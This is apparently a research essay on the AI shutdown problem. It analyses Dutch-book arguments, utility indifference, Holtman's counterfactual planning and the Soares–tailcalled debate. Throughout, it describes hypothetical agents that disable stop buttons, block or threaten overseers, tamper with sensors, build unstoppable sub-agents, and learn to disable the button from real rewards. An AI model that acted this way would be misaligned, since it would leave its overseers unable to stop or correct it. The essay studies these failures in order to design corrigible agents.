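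Turning this into a sure loss requires two bets at different times. *Dutch-Booking CDT* (Demski, 2019) uses the Death in Damascus story, in which a man can stay in the city or run, and Death has predicted his choice and is waiting wherever he will be. A causal agent stays or runs with equal probability and believes it has an even chance of escaping.

1. Together with the choice, a bookmaker offers a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. The agent values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and accepts.
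2. Straight after the choice, the bookmaker offers 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if the agent survives. The agent now treats its choice as evidence of where Death is, sees no chance of surviving, and accepts.
3. The two payments of 3 cancel, so the agent has lost 0.5 whether it lives or dies.

The agent loses even if it foresees the second offer, because the bookmaker makes that offer whether or not the agent took the first. In step 1, the agent still expects the side bet to add 0.5.

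Demski later put the argument in a general form, with the order of the two estimates reversed. Let C be the expected utility of an act when the agent intervenes on it, and E the expected utility when the agent conditions on it. Suppose C is higher than E. Before the decision, the bookmaker sells a contract that pays C − U if the agent performs the act, where U is the utility it actually gets, and is void otherwise. In advance, the agent values this at

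P(act) × (C − E).

While deciding, the agent uses C as its estimate of U, so the contract looks worthless to it if it performs the act. If it doesn't perform the act, the contract is void. Either way, it will give up the contract for a small payment.

Cheryl and her banana supply the numbers. Eating the banana has an expected utility of −4.2 if she intervenes and −12.1 if she conditions. The contract pays her 14.8 if she eats a banana and gets a migraine, and charges her 5.2 if she eats one and doesn't. Before breakfast, she expects to follow her usual habits and eat a banana with probability 0.26, and a banana would put the chance of a migraine at 0.654. The contract is therefore worth

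0.26 × (0.654 × 14.8 − 0.346 × 5.2) = 2.05,

and she pays 2 for it. At the table she treats eating as an intervention, so the chance of a migraine is 0.26 and the contract is worth 0.26 × 14.8 − 0.74 × 5.2 = 0. She takes 1 point to accept the other side of it, and she is down 1 point whatever she eats.

If Cheryl ate bananas a tenth as often and the risk given a banana stayed the same, the contract would be worth a tenth as much, and the most a bookmaker could take from her would also fall to a tenth. Demski concludes that the gap between the two estimates becomes easier to tolerate as the act becomes less likely. The argument fails for an act the agent is sure it won't perform. It also fails if Cheryl expects her choice to be unaffected by her deficiency, because her two estimates then agree.

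One critic tested the argument on an agent that always goes left unless a cosmic ray scrambles its circuits. Going right is therefore strong evidence of a cosmic ray, but doesn't cause one. The critic thought that a bet large enough to profit from this would make going right the best choice, and going right would then no longer be evidence of a ray. Demski answered by shrinking the bets. If a ray has a probability of one in a million, the agent will pay a millionth of a point in advance for a promise of 2 points if it goes right and there is a ray. While deciding, it will sell the same promise for a tenth of what it paid, so it is certain to lose 0.9 millionths of a point.

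Another critic objected that if the agent performs an act only by accident, it never gets to choose whether to sell the contract in the cases that give the contract its value. Demski replied that causal decision theory still recommends the losing trades, and that this counts against it as a theory of what agents should do. He sees the argument as a reason for the two kinds of estimate to agree, not as a victory for evidential decision theory.

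### Boxes filled by a predictor

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example that needs only one decision. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so buying loses 25 cents on average.

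A causal buyer reasons that the boxes are already full or empty. At least one of them contains money, so the buyer's probabilities of finding money in each box add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/2. That box looks worth at least $1.50, so the buyer takes it.

To make the loss certain, the seller visits on Monday and offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that on Tuesday it will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays. It could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

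Oesterheld and Conitzer go through the replies open to a causal decision theorist:

- **Nobody could predict the buyer well enough.** The seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. At 55% accuracy she can put $2.10 in the boxes, and the buyer will still expect a profit and still lose about 5 cents. If the buyer tosses a coin to be unpredictable, a seller who sees the toss can empty both boxes.
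- **The case is irrelevant.** Oesterheld and Conitzer expect few decision theorists to say so, since the theory made its name on similar puzzles, and a program whose source code the seller has read is easy to predict.
- **Plans made at different times may reasonably conflict.** They accept this where something has changed in between, such as the agent losing its influence over a prediction. Between Monday and Tuesday, nothing changes except which decision the buyer is facing.
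- **The theory needs a repair.** A buyer that follows the plan it would have committed to on Monday avoids the 20 cents but still loses money on a single offer. A buyer that considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the worst of them declines both boxes.

They think the last repair is worth considering because it keeps the principle that an agent should prefer an option that causes a better result in every possible state of the world. Otherwise, they call their example "a devastating counterexample" to the orthodox theory.

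### Bets on the laws of nature

Other bets depend on an agent's choices having causes themselves. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* discusses two that philosophers have used to argue against causal decision theory. Both assume that the past and the laws of nature determine everything.

The simpler bet pays $1 if the past and the laws determine that the agent accepts it, and charges $1 if they don't. Accepting therefore always wins $1. But suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the past and the laws determine that it accepts. If it applies an intervention in Pearl's sense to its choice, that probability stays at 40% whatever it chooses, so accepting looks worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −$0.20 and it declines. Taylor's bet on the operator and the button has the same structure, because both are bets on whether a variable agrees with its causes.

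The other bet comes from Arif Ahmed. The agent is almost certain that a proposition L correctly states the laws of nature. It must choose between a bet that pays $1 if L is true and one that pays $1 if L is false. Some versions of causal decision theory evaluate choices using what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. On a standard account, a different choice would have needed a tiny "miracle" that broke the actual laws. So an agent that bets on L must accept that if it had bet against L, L would have been false and it would have won. These versions therefore permit the agent to bet against something it is almost sure of.

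McNamara blames the account of "would have", not the idea that agents should choose by the effects of their actions. The meaning of a "would have" statement depends on the context. Suppose a man stood on a roof with no net below. We can truthfully say that if he had jumped, he would have died. But somebody who knows he isn't suicidal can also truthfully say that he would have lived, because he would have jumped only if there had been a net. McNamara's version of the theory takes account of this and recommends the sensible bets.

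In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz examines a different repair, which counts an outcome only if the act would cause it or it would happen anyway. This excludes a broken law, because no bet causes one. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco replies to a related dilemma posed by Adam Elga. She treats the laws as something like a predictor and relies on the fact that an option's causal expected utility can shift as the agent becomes more confident of choosing it.

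A planner that uses a causal graph is unlikely to lose Ahmed's bet. No arrow runs from the agent's choice to the laws, so an intervention on the choice leaves L almost certain, and the planner bets on L. Such a planner loses the simpler bet, because the payoff depends on the link that the intervention removes.

### When the button belongs to somebody else

Discussing Ahmed's work in *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz mentions philosophers who hold that agents should regard the acts they are deliberating about as evidentially independent of the past. Causal decision theorists can appeal to this view in their defence, but the designer of a stop button cannot, because the view covers only an agent's own acts and it is the operator who presses the button.

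Exploiting the agent is also easier. Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller has to predict the buyer, whereas a trader who wants to profit from a severed correlation only has to look at the lamp. Although rare events bring in little on average, as in Demski's argument, the trader can choose when to bet. A ticket on a fault that occurs once in 10,000 rounds is nearly worthless in advance, but the trader can wait for the lamp and then bet as much as the agent allows.

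A true Dutch book needs something more, because a planner that always uses the same altered model has consistent prices. It becomes possible if the agent intervenes on future presses but treats past ones as ordinary evidence, as a designer might well want so that the agent can learn from them. Take the variant with no lamp:

1. Before the run, the agent pays 0.15 for the ticket on a fault and no press, which its planning model values at 0.156.
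2. If the operator presses stop, the ticket is void and the agent has lost 0.15.
3. If the operator doesn't press, the trader offers 0.03 for a promise to pay 1 if there was a fault. The agent now takes the unpressed button as evidence, puts the chance of a fault at 0.026, and accepts. The ticket and the promise cancel, and the agent has lost 0.12.

As in the Damascus case, the trader makes the later offer whether or not the agent bought the ticket. The trader profits in every case and needs no information that the agent lacks. A designer can prevent this by permanently severing the button from its causes, but the agent will then still put the chance of a fault at 20% after a run that the operator chose not to stop.

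Agents with path-specific objectives do better here. They misprice the ticket only when they provoke a press, and otherwise price it at 0.02. For example, an agent that is about to rush with the lamp off will sell a ticket on a press for 0.06 when it is worth 0.6.

### Whose money is it?

Some of these agents can lose bets without losing anything they value. Utility indifference compensates an agent for whatever it expects to lose after a press, so the agent will promise to give up 100 points after a press in return for 1 point now. With the lamp on, its owner loses 89 points on average from this bet. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted this effective disbelief, so an agent that makes bad bets against a press is working as intended.

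*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. It proves that, under some further conditions, such agents will ignore how likely each length is. An agent like this has no preference between a short run with little money and a long run with a lot. If it gives up money in short runs to gain some in long ones, at odds set without regard to the lamp, it hasn't ended up with anything it disprefers.

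The defence also covers the planner with a weight of 0.22. It buys exactly the tickets that an accurate planner would buy if it valued a point 7.8 times as much as usual in rounds with a fault and no press, and about a quarter as much in rounds with a fault and a press. In general, as long as the agent can't change the odds and gives no probability to the impossible, one can redescribe its false probabilities as unusual values, and one can't tell from the bets alone which description is right.

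But the owner doesn't share those values. A point spent on a useless warranty is lost whether or not the operator pressed stop, and the agent's objective gives it no reason to notice the loss or stop buying. The defence also fails for an agent that accepts the three-step trade above. That agent loses 0.15 if there is a press and 0.12 if there isn't, so the trade is a loss however the two cases are valued.

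### Should every part intervene on the same variables?

In his post on the two-subagent design, Wentworth imagines Demski saying that different subsystems should intervene on the same variables, or someone will be able to pump money out of them. The operator intervenes on the button when planning, because pressing it is the operator's own act, so Wentworth tentatively argues that the AI's subsystems should intervene on it too. If an unexploitable system behaves like a market, he continues, the AI should then look like a market of subagents that each set the button to a different value, which is roughly what he and Lorell proposed.

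The argument seems weakest where it moves from the operator to the AI. An operator who has noticed a fault and is deciding whether to press the button already knows the reasons for pressing, so severing the button from its causes removes no information. The AI may not know those reasons, and for the AI the same intervention does remove information. Agreement among the AI's parts also doesn't protect it from outsiders who keep the button's causes in their models, whom Taylor expected to win the bets. The trader that would protect the AI from them has to use the unaltered model, so adding it breaks the rule.

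## Keeping the world model accurate in an agent that learns

An agent can plan with a false probability and still forecast correctly if its designers keep the altered model it plans with separate from the world model it forecasts with. This is easy in theory, where the designer supplies the world model. But a learning agent builds its world model from experience, and if the same learning process also takes in the altered model, the agent can come to believe the false probability. Experience may also correct the false probability, which would remove the indifference to the button that the designer wanted.

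### One model for learning, another for planning

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, by Koen Holtman, describes an agent with two causal graphs. The "learning world" is the real environment with the agent in it. The "planning world" is a model that the agent builds for itself and that differs from reality on purpose. At every step, the agent goes through the same routine:

1. It adds its last state, action and result to a record.
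2. A learning system turns the record into a predictor of how the environment responds to actions.
3. The agent builds a planning world from the predictor and the present state, leaving out whatever the designer wants it to ignore.
4. It finds the best policy for the planning world and carries out that policy's next action in the real one.

The planning world of Holtman's stop-button agent leaves out the agent's safety interlocks. In the real world, a rule outside the planner makes the agent do nothing once somebody presses the button, a time limit runs out, or the agent's expected score in the planning world passes a ceiling. Holtman treats passing the ceiling as a sign that the agent has become too powerful. In the planning world, people can still press the button, but the agent carries on acting.

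In the lamp example, the planning world contains the fault, the lamp, the operator and the press. When the lamp is on, the probability of a press is 0.9, as in reality. But because a press doesn't stop anything in the planning world, continuing scores 10, disabling the button first scores 9 and winding down scores 4. The agent therefore continues in every round without disabling the button, and its actual average score is 4.5.

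The utility-indifferent agent gets the same average, but its error is elsewhere. An intervention on the button deletes the arrows into it, while Holtman's design deletes the arrow out of it. His agent would correctly value a ticket on a press at 0.9 when the lamp is on, and would still treat a press as evidence of a fault. But it would be wrong about what a press does, so it would accept almost nothing for a ticket that pays 1 point if the machine stops.

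More learning doesn't remove this mistake, because the agent rebuilds the planning world with the same omission at every step. Holtman judges the learning system by how closely its predictor matches the real environment, without reference to any reward. He also rejects the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent will come to see its interlocks as obstacles and remove them. The real agent copies the actions of an agent in the planning world. Only the planning-world agent has the reward function, and it has no interlocks to remove.

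### What the separation doesn't protect

The planner has to predict what would happen if the agent kept working after a press. The record contains no examples of this, because the agent did nothing after every real press. A record of a thousand presses, with no output after any of them, fits both a predictor in which work produces output whatever the state of the button and one in which work produces nothing while the button is down. With the second predictor, a press ends production in the planning world too, so the agent again has a reason to disable the button.

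Holtman discusses a closely related problem, in which the predictor includes the agent's own hardware and forecasts what that hardware will do, instead of how the environment responds to a chosen action. Such a predictor can match the record perfectly. He rules it out by requiring the predictor to be right about every combination of state and action, including those that never occurred. To meet this requirement, he relies on random exploration and a preference for simple predictors. Here exploration can't supply the missing cases, because allowing random actions would defeat the purpose of a stop, so only the preference for simplicity remains.

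The planning world also contains people, and a better learning system will model them more accurately. Holtman imagines an agent that wants paperclips and considers threatening to kill everyone who doesn't help to make them. The people in its planning world expect the button to work, so the threat is more convincing if the agent first blocks their access to it. Blocking the button benefits the agent only through its effect on what people do. If the agent predicts that its overseers would always get to the button in time, this incentive disappears.

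Those people may also discover that their controls don't work. Holtman reports simulations of a related agent in which the people in the planning world attack the agent for this reason, which affects how the real agent behaves. Taylor has much the same worry about people who turn to bombs when the button won't move.

The related agent has a terminal through which people can replace its reward function. An ordinary planner would type in a function that awards 10 to the power of 10,000 points, and would fight for control of the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman's version scores the whole future with the current reward function, so it has no reason to control what people type in later. It still has a reason to take the terminal apart if scrap metal is useful for making paperclips. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and leave cheaper scrap nearby.

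Some of his other safeguards work only if the agent's forecasts are well calibrated. To stop an agent from tampering with its sensors, he caps the total reward it could gain at B and fines it 200 × B if alarms detect an intrusion. An agent that expects to escape detection 99% of the time faces an average fine of 2B, so it doesn't tamper. But if its learning system wrongly estimated the risk of detection at one in a thousand, the average fine would be only 0.2B, and tampering could look worthwhile.

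Holtman also suggests trapping the agent with a "honeypot" button that gives more reward than any tampering could. The alarms protecting the button would carry a smaller penalty for tripping them than the ones around the agent's hardware. An agent that has learned to fool alarms will therefore go for the honeypot first, and pressing the button triggers a real interlock. The agent doesn't disable the interlock beforehand because its planning world doesn't include it.

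### Do the agent's successors ignore the button?

An agent can also build other machines that act for it. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) earlier tried to make an agent build only machines that people can stop. His design adds a correction to the reward, like the one from Soares and colleagues, and he tested it in a simulated car factory.

The factory makes 10 cars per step for 25 steps. Petrol cars earn 2 points each until people press a button that forbids them, and lose 2 points each afterwards. Electric cars always earn 1. People press the button after step 6 unless the agent lobbies for an earlier or later press, which it can do by giving up one car. The agent lobbies for delay without the correction, but stops lobbying with it at every level of lobbying power Holtman tried.

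The simulated agent has perfect foresight, which makes its odd behaviour easy to see. In one run, it can interrupt production at step 6 to build a better petrol line. It correctly predicts that people will press the button immediately afterwards, but it builds the line anyway and never uses it. In another run, something will disable electric production at step 10 unless the agent gives up one petrol car at step 3. The agent keeps the car, and after step 10 it can't make anything useful.

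To fix this, Holtman added a safeguard that subtracts 10,000 points from the agent's score at any step where an agent following the after-press rewards from then on couldn't score at least 5. He then let the agent build a second petrol line, run by a sub-agent. One version stops if the main agent signals it, and the other never stops. Both versions make 10 cars per step and cost the same.

| Main agent | Second line it builds |
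|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable |
| Correction | Either, with no preference |
| Correction and safeguard | Stoppable |
| 90% of the correction, no safeguard | Stoppable, but the agent lobbies a little |

In the comments on *A shutdown problem proposal*, a reader suggested that this work had already solved the problem. Wentworth spent about an hour on the paper and concluded that it hadn't. He argued that until the button is pressed, the agent plans as if it will pursue the old rewards forever, so it should prefer successors that do the same. A defender of the design pointed to the simulation, where the corrected agent has no preference and the safeguard makes it choose the stoppable line. Wentworth answered with a simpler test, in which the agent chooses once, at the start, between a machine that makes one petrol car per step forever and one that switches to electric cars when somebody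 presses the button. He expected the corrected agent to choose the petrol-only machine, and he was less sure about the agent with the safeguard.

The two sides were discussing different machines. In the simulation, the sub-agent stops only when the main agent tells it to. After a press, the correction gives the main agent the reward it would have received if it had kept its old objective. An agent with that objective would never send the stop signal, so the stoppable line looks as productive as the other one. Wentworth's machine responds to the button directly, so it switches to electric cars even in the imagined future where the main agent carries on as before. With the simulations' discount factor of 0.9 and no time limit, petrol cars are worth 20 points from the moment of the press and electric cars 10, so the corrected agent prefers the machine that ignores the button, as Wentworth said.

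The safeguard reverses this choice. After a press, an agent with the new rewards would score −20 from the machine that ignores the button and 10 from the one that switches, so only the machine that ignores the button incurs the fine from then on. But the safeguard checks a total score, so a factory's earnings can offset the machine's losses. If the agent also keeps its own factory, which can make 10 electric cars per step, it can expect 100 points after a press. The machine that ignores the button lowers this to 80, still well above the threshold of 5, so the agent avoids the fine and again prefers that machine. In the simulation, the safeguard detected the unstoppable line because it lost 20 points per step while the main factory could earn at most 10.

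Holtman acknowledges another gap of this kind. A sub-agent that makes only petrol engines does not reduce the after-press rewards, which count finished cars, so the design gives the main agent no reason to make it stoppable. He hoped that capable agents would usually want to keep control of their sub-agents, since their own goals might change. By 2021 he was describing the general problem of stopping sub-agents as unsolved. The power ceiling in his later design would stop the main agent, but not a sub-agent that was already running.

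### Training in worlds where people's wishes have no causes

Holtman's agent learns in the real world but plans in a counterfactual one. A 2021 proposal by a writer known as tailcalled instead trains the agent's behaviour in counterfactual worlds. This design uses an intervention to set whether people want to stop the AI, and does not intervene on the button itself.

Let V be the AI's ordinary utility, and let B be 1 if somebody presses the button and the AI shuts down within about a minute. The AI maximises

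B given do(people try to stop it) + V given do(nobody tries to stop it).

The training needs an accurate simulator that models physics and people separately, so that the designer can swap in people with either wish. Nothing the AI does in either world changes what people want, so training never teaches it to influence them.

Here the agent learns the false probability. The simulator may correctly model that faults alarm operators, but the agent has only experienced worlds where nothing causes people's wishes, so the lamp has never helped it predict what people want.

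Nate Soares, the lead author of *Corrigibility*, argued at length with tailcalled about what such an agent would do. Besides his example of an AI that locks the doors because people's objections have ordinary causes, he thought the agent would have an incentive to find out early which kind of world it was in, so that it wouldn't have to prepare for both. It might do this by frightening people and watching whether they try to press the button.

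tailcalled agreed that the agent would want to know, but not that it would frighten anybody. If people's wishes never depend on the AI, frightening them reveals nothing that watching them wouldn't. People who want to press a button will press it if they can, so the AI learns fastest by keeping the button within reach. This reply depends on how people behave in the simulator. Soares pointed out that the AI might still find ways to make people reveal their wishes sooner, and tailcalled conceded that some psychological pressure could work, such as pretending that the button was about to become inaccessible.

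The original proposal also suggested changing people's wishes partway through a simulated run, so that the agent couldn't tell at once which world it was in. Soares showed that this could make things worse. He imagined an agent that expects a coin toss at some unknown time to determine what people want, and believes that the chance the toss is still to come halves every year. If people ask it to stop in the first few days, it thinks the toss has almost certainly not happened yet. It resists because it may still need to do its ordinary work. After twenty years, the chance that the toss hasn't happened is about one in a million, so the agent believes people who say they want it to stop.

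In response, tailcalled redefined the two cases as one where somebody tries to stop the AI at some point and one where nobody ever does. Soares eventually restated the idea as an AI that is certain its behaviour doesn't affect whether people will want it stopped, and that should shut down if they ever want this strongly enough. He couldn't quickly break this version and called it progress. Such an AI sees no benefit in hiding its goals, because it thinks honesty can't make anyone more likely to stop it.

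He was still uneasy about an agent that acts on a false belief, because other people could win bets against it. tailcalled gave a worrying example in which somebody offers the AI $100,000 if it does something very unsafe and nobody shuts it down. An agent that thinks the unsafe act won't affect its chance of being stopped will find the offer attractive. The false belief then gives the agent a reason to do harm, and it can also lose the agent money.

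Soares also compared the proposal with one that he and his colleagues had considered, in which a hidden variable outside physics determines whether the AI should stop. Once the button is down, that agent behaves as if the variable were true, but it doesn't treat the button as evidence about the variable. Because tailcalled's agent does treat the button as evidence, it has a reason to keep the button working. Soares thought this also made its beliefs more brittle.

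### Would the agent notice?

The remaining disagreement was about learning. Soares argued that a capable agent would notice during training that people never react to being threatened, even though everything else in its world obeys ordinary cause and effect. The simplest explanation is that normal physics applies everywhere except around people's brains, where some outside force acts. When the agent reaches the real world and people do react, it can conclude that the force is gone. Nothing in its training determines what it does next. It might also conclude, correctly, that it can now control which half of its objective applies, which would again give it a reason to manipulate people.

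tailcalled doubted that a neural network would reason like this. If a general rule fails in every training episode, the network can simply learn an exception. Its general knowledge of people might predict alarm, while some other connection cancels that prediction wherever stopping the AI is concerned. And an agent that shuts down soon after people object has little time to discover that its world has changed. But tailcalled admitted to having underestimated the problem, and expected this design to have more trouble with unfamiliar situations than Holtman's.

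In the lamp example, experience could correct the agent within a few dozen rounds. Suppose the agent begins almost certain that the operator's wish is a coin toss, but gives the true rule a one-in-a-million chance. Each round then provides an average of 0.68 bits of evidence for the true rule, which equals the average loss per round from a fixed weight of 1/2. Overcoming odds of a million to one takes about 20 bits, or roughly 30 rounds. If the agent instead begins with the true overall rate of 0.22, it takes about 45 rounds. The more the agent loses per round because of the cut, the faster it will learn the true rule, provided it gave that rule some probability at the start.

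If the agent gives the true rule a probability of exactly zero, no amount of evidence will make it accept that rule, but it may still look for other explanations of what it sees. Faults and presses are clearly correlated, and if the agent believes that nothing can cause a press, it can suppose that the operator's wish to stop the machine causes faults. This reversed arrow fits the ordinary data perfectly, with a fault in 82% of rounds where the operator wants to stop the machine and 2.6% of the others. The agent would then correctly read the lamp as a sign of a coming press and wind down, while still believing that it can't influence the operator.

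That works only until somebody changes the machine. Suppose engineers test the system by causing faults at random, and the agent knows it. The operator still presses in 90% of rounds with a fault. The agent thinks wishes cause faults, so it learns nothing about the operator from a fault that the engineers caused. It goes back to 0.22 and continues, although continuing is worth −12.5.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent stays close to the best possible score under a wide enough range of interventions on its environment, it must have learned an approximately correct causal model of the variables that affect its score. If it always gets the best possible score, the model must be exact. In the lamp example, an agent that adaptable can't be wrong about whether faults cause presses.

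The theorem gives Soares's argument some support but doesn't settle the matter. It concerns agents that score well, and tailcalled's agent is scored in simulated worlds where wishes have no causes. To score well there, the agent needs an accurate model of those worlds, and that model might have no arrows into wishes. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment variables that its score depends on. The theorem therefore bears only on the collateral cut, not on the cut the designer intended, which removes the arrow from the agent's action to the button.

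Sometimes a learner needs an intervention to keep its beliefs accurate. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies models that learn by imitating experts and then mistake their own actions for evidence. Suppose experts can see the lamp and wind down only when it is on. A model that can't see the lamp copies them by winding down in a random fifth of rounds. If it interprets its own action as it would an expert's, it concludes that there must be a fault and puts the chance of a press at 0.9, when the true chance is still 0.22. The model can avoid this error by treating its own actions as interventions, which give no evidence about the fault. This works for the same reason that Cheryl can ignore her banana as evidence, but it doesn't justify treating the operator's actions as interventions.

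In the comments on *A shutdown problem proposal*, Everitt listed making an agent that "doesn't override its hard-coded false beliefs" among the main difficulties still to solve. Holtman's separation is one answer, since the omission is in the code that builds the planning world, where the learning system can't change it. But that protection lasts only while the planner itself doesn't learn from results. If a designer also trains the agent's choices on its real scores, the agent will learn to wind down when the lamp is on, which raises its average from 4.5 to 7.8 and repairs the collateral cut. The same training will then teach it to disable the button, which raises the average to 9.
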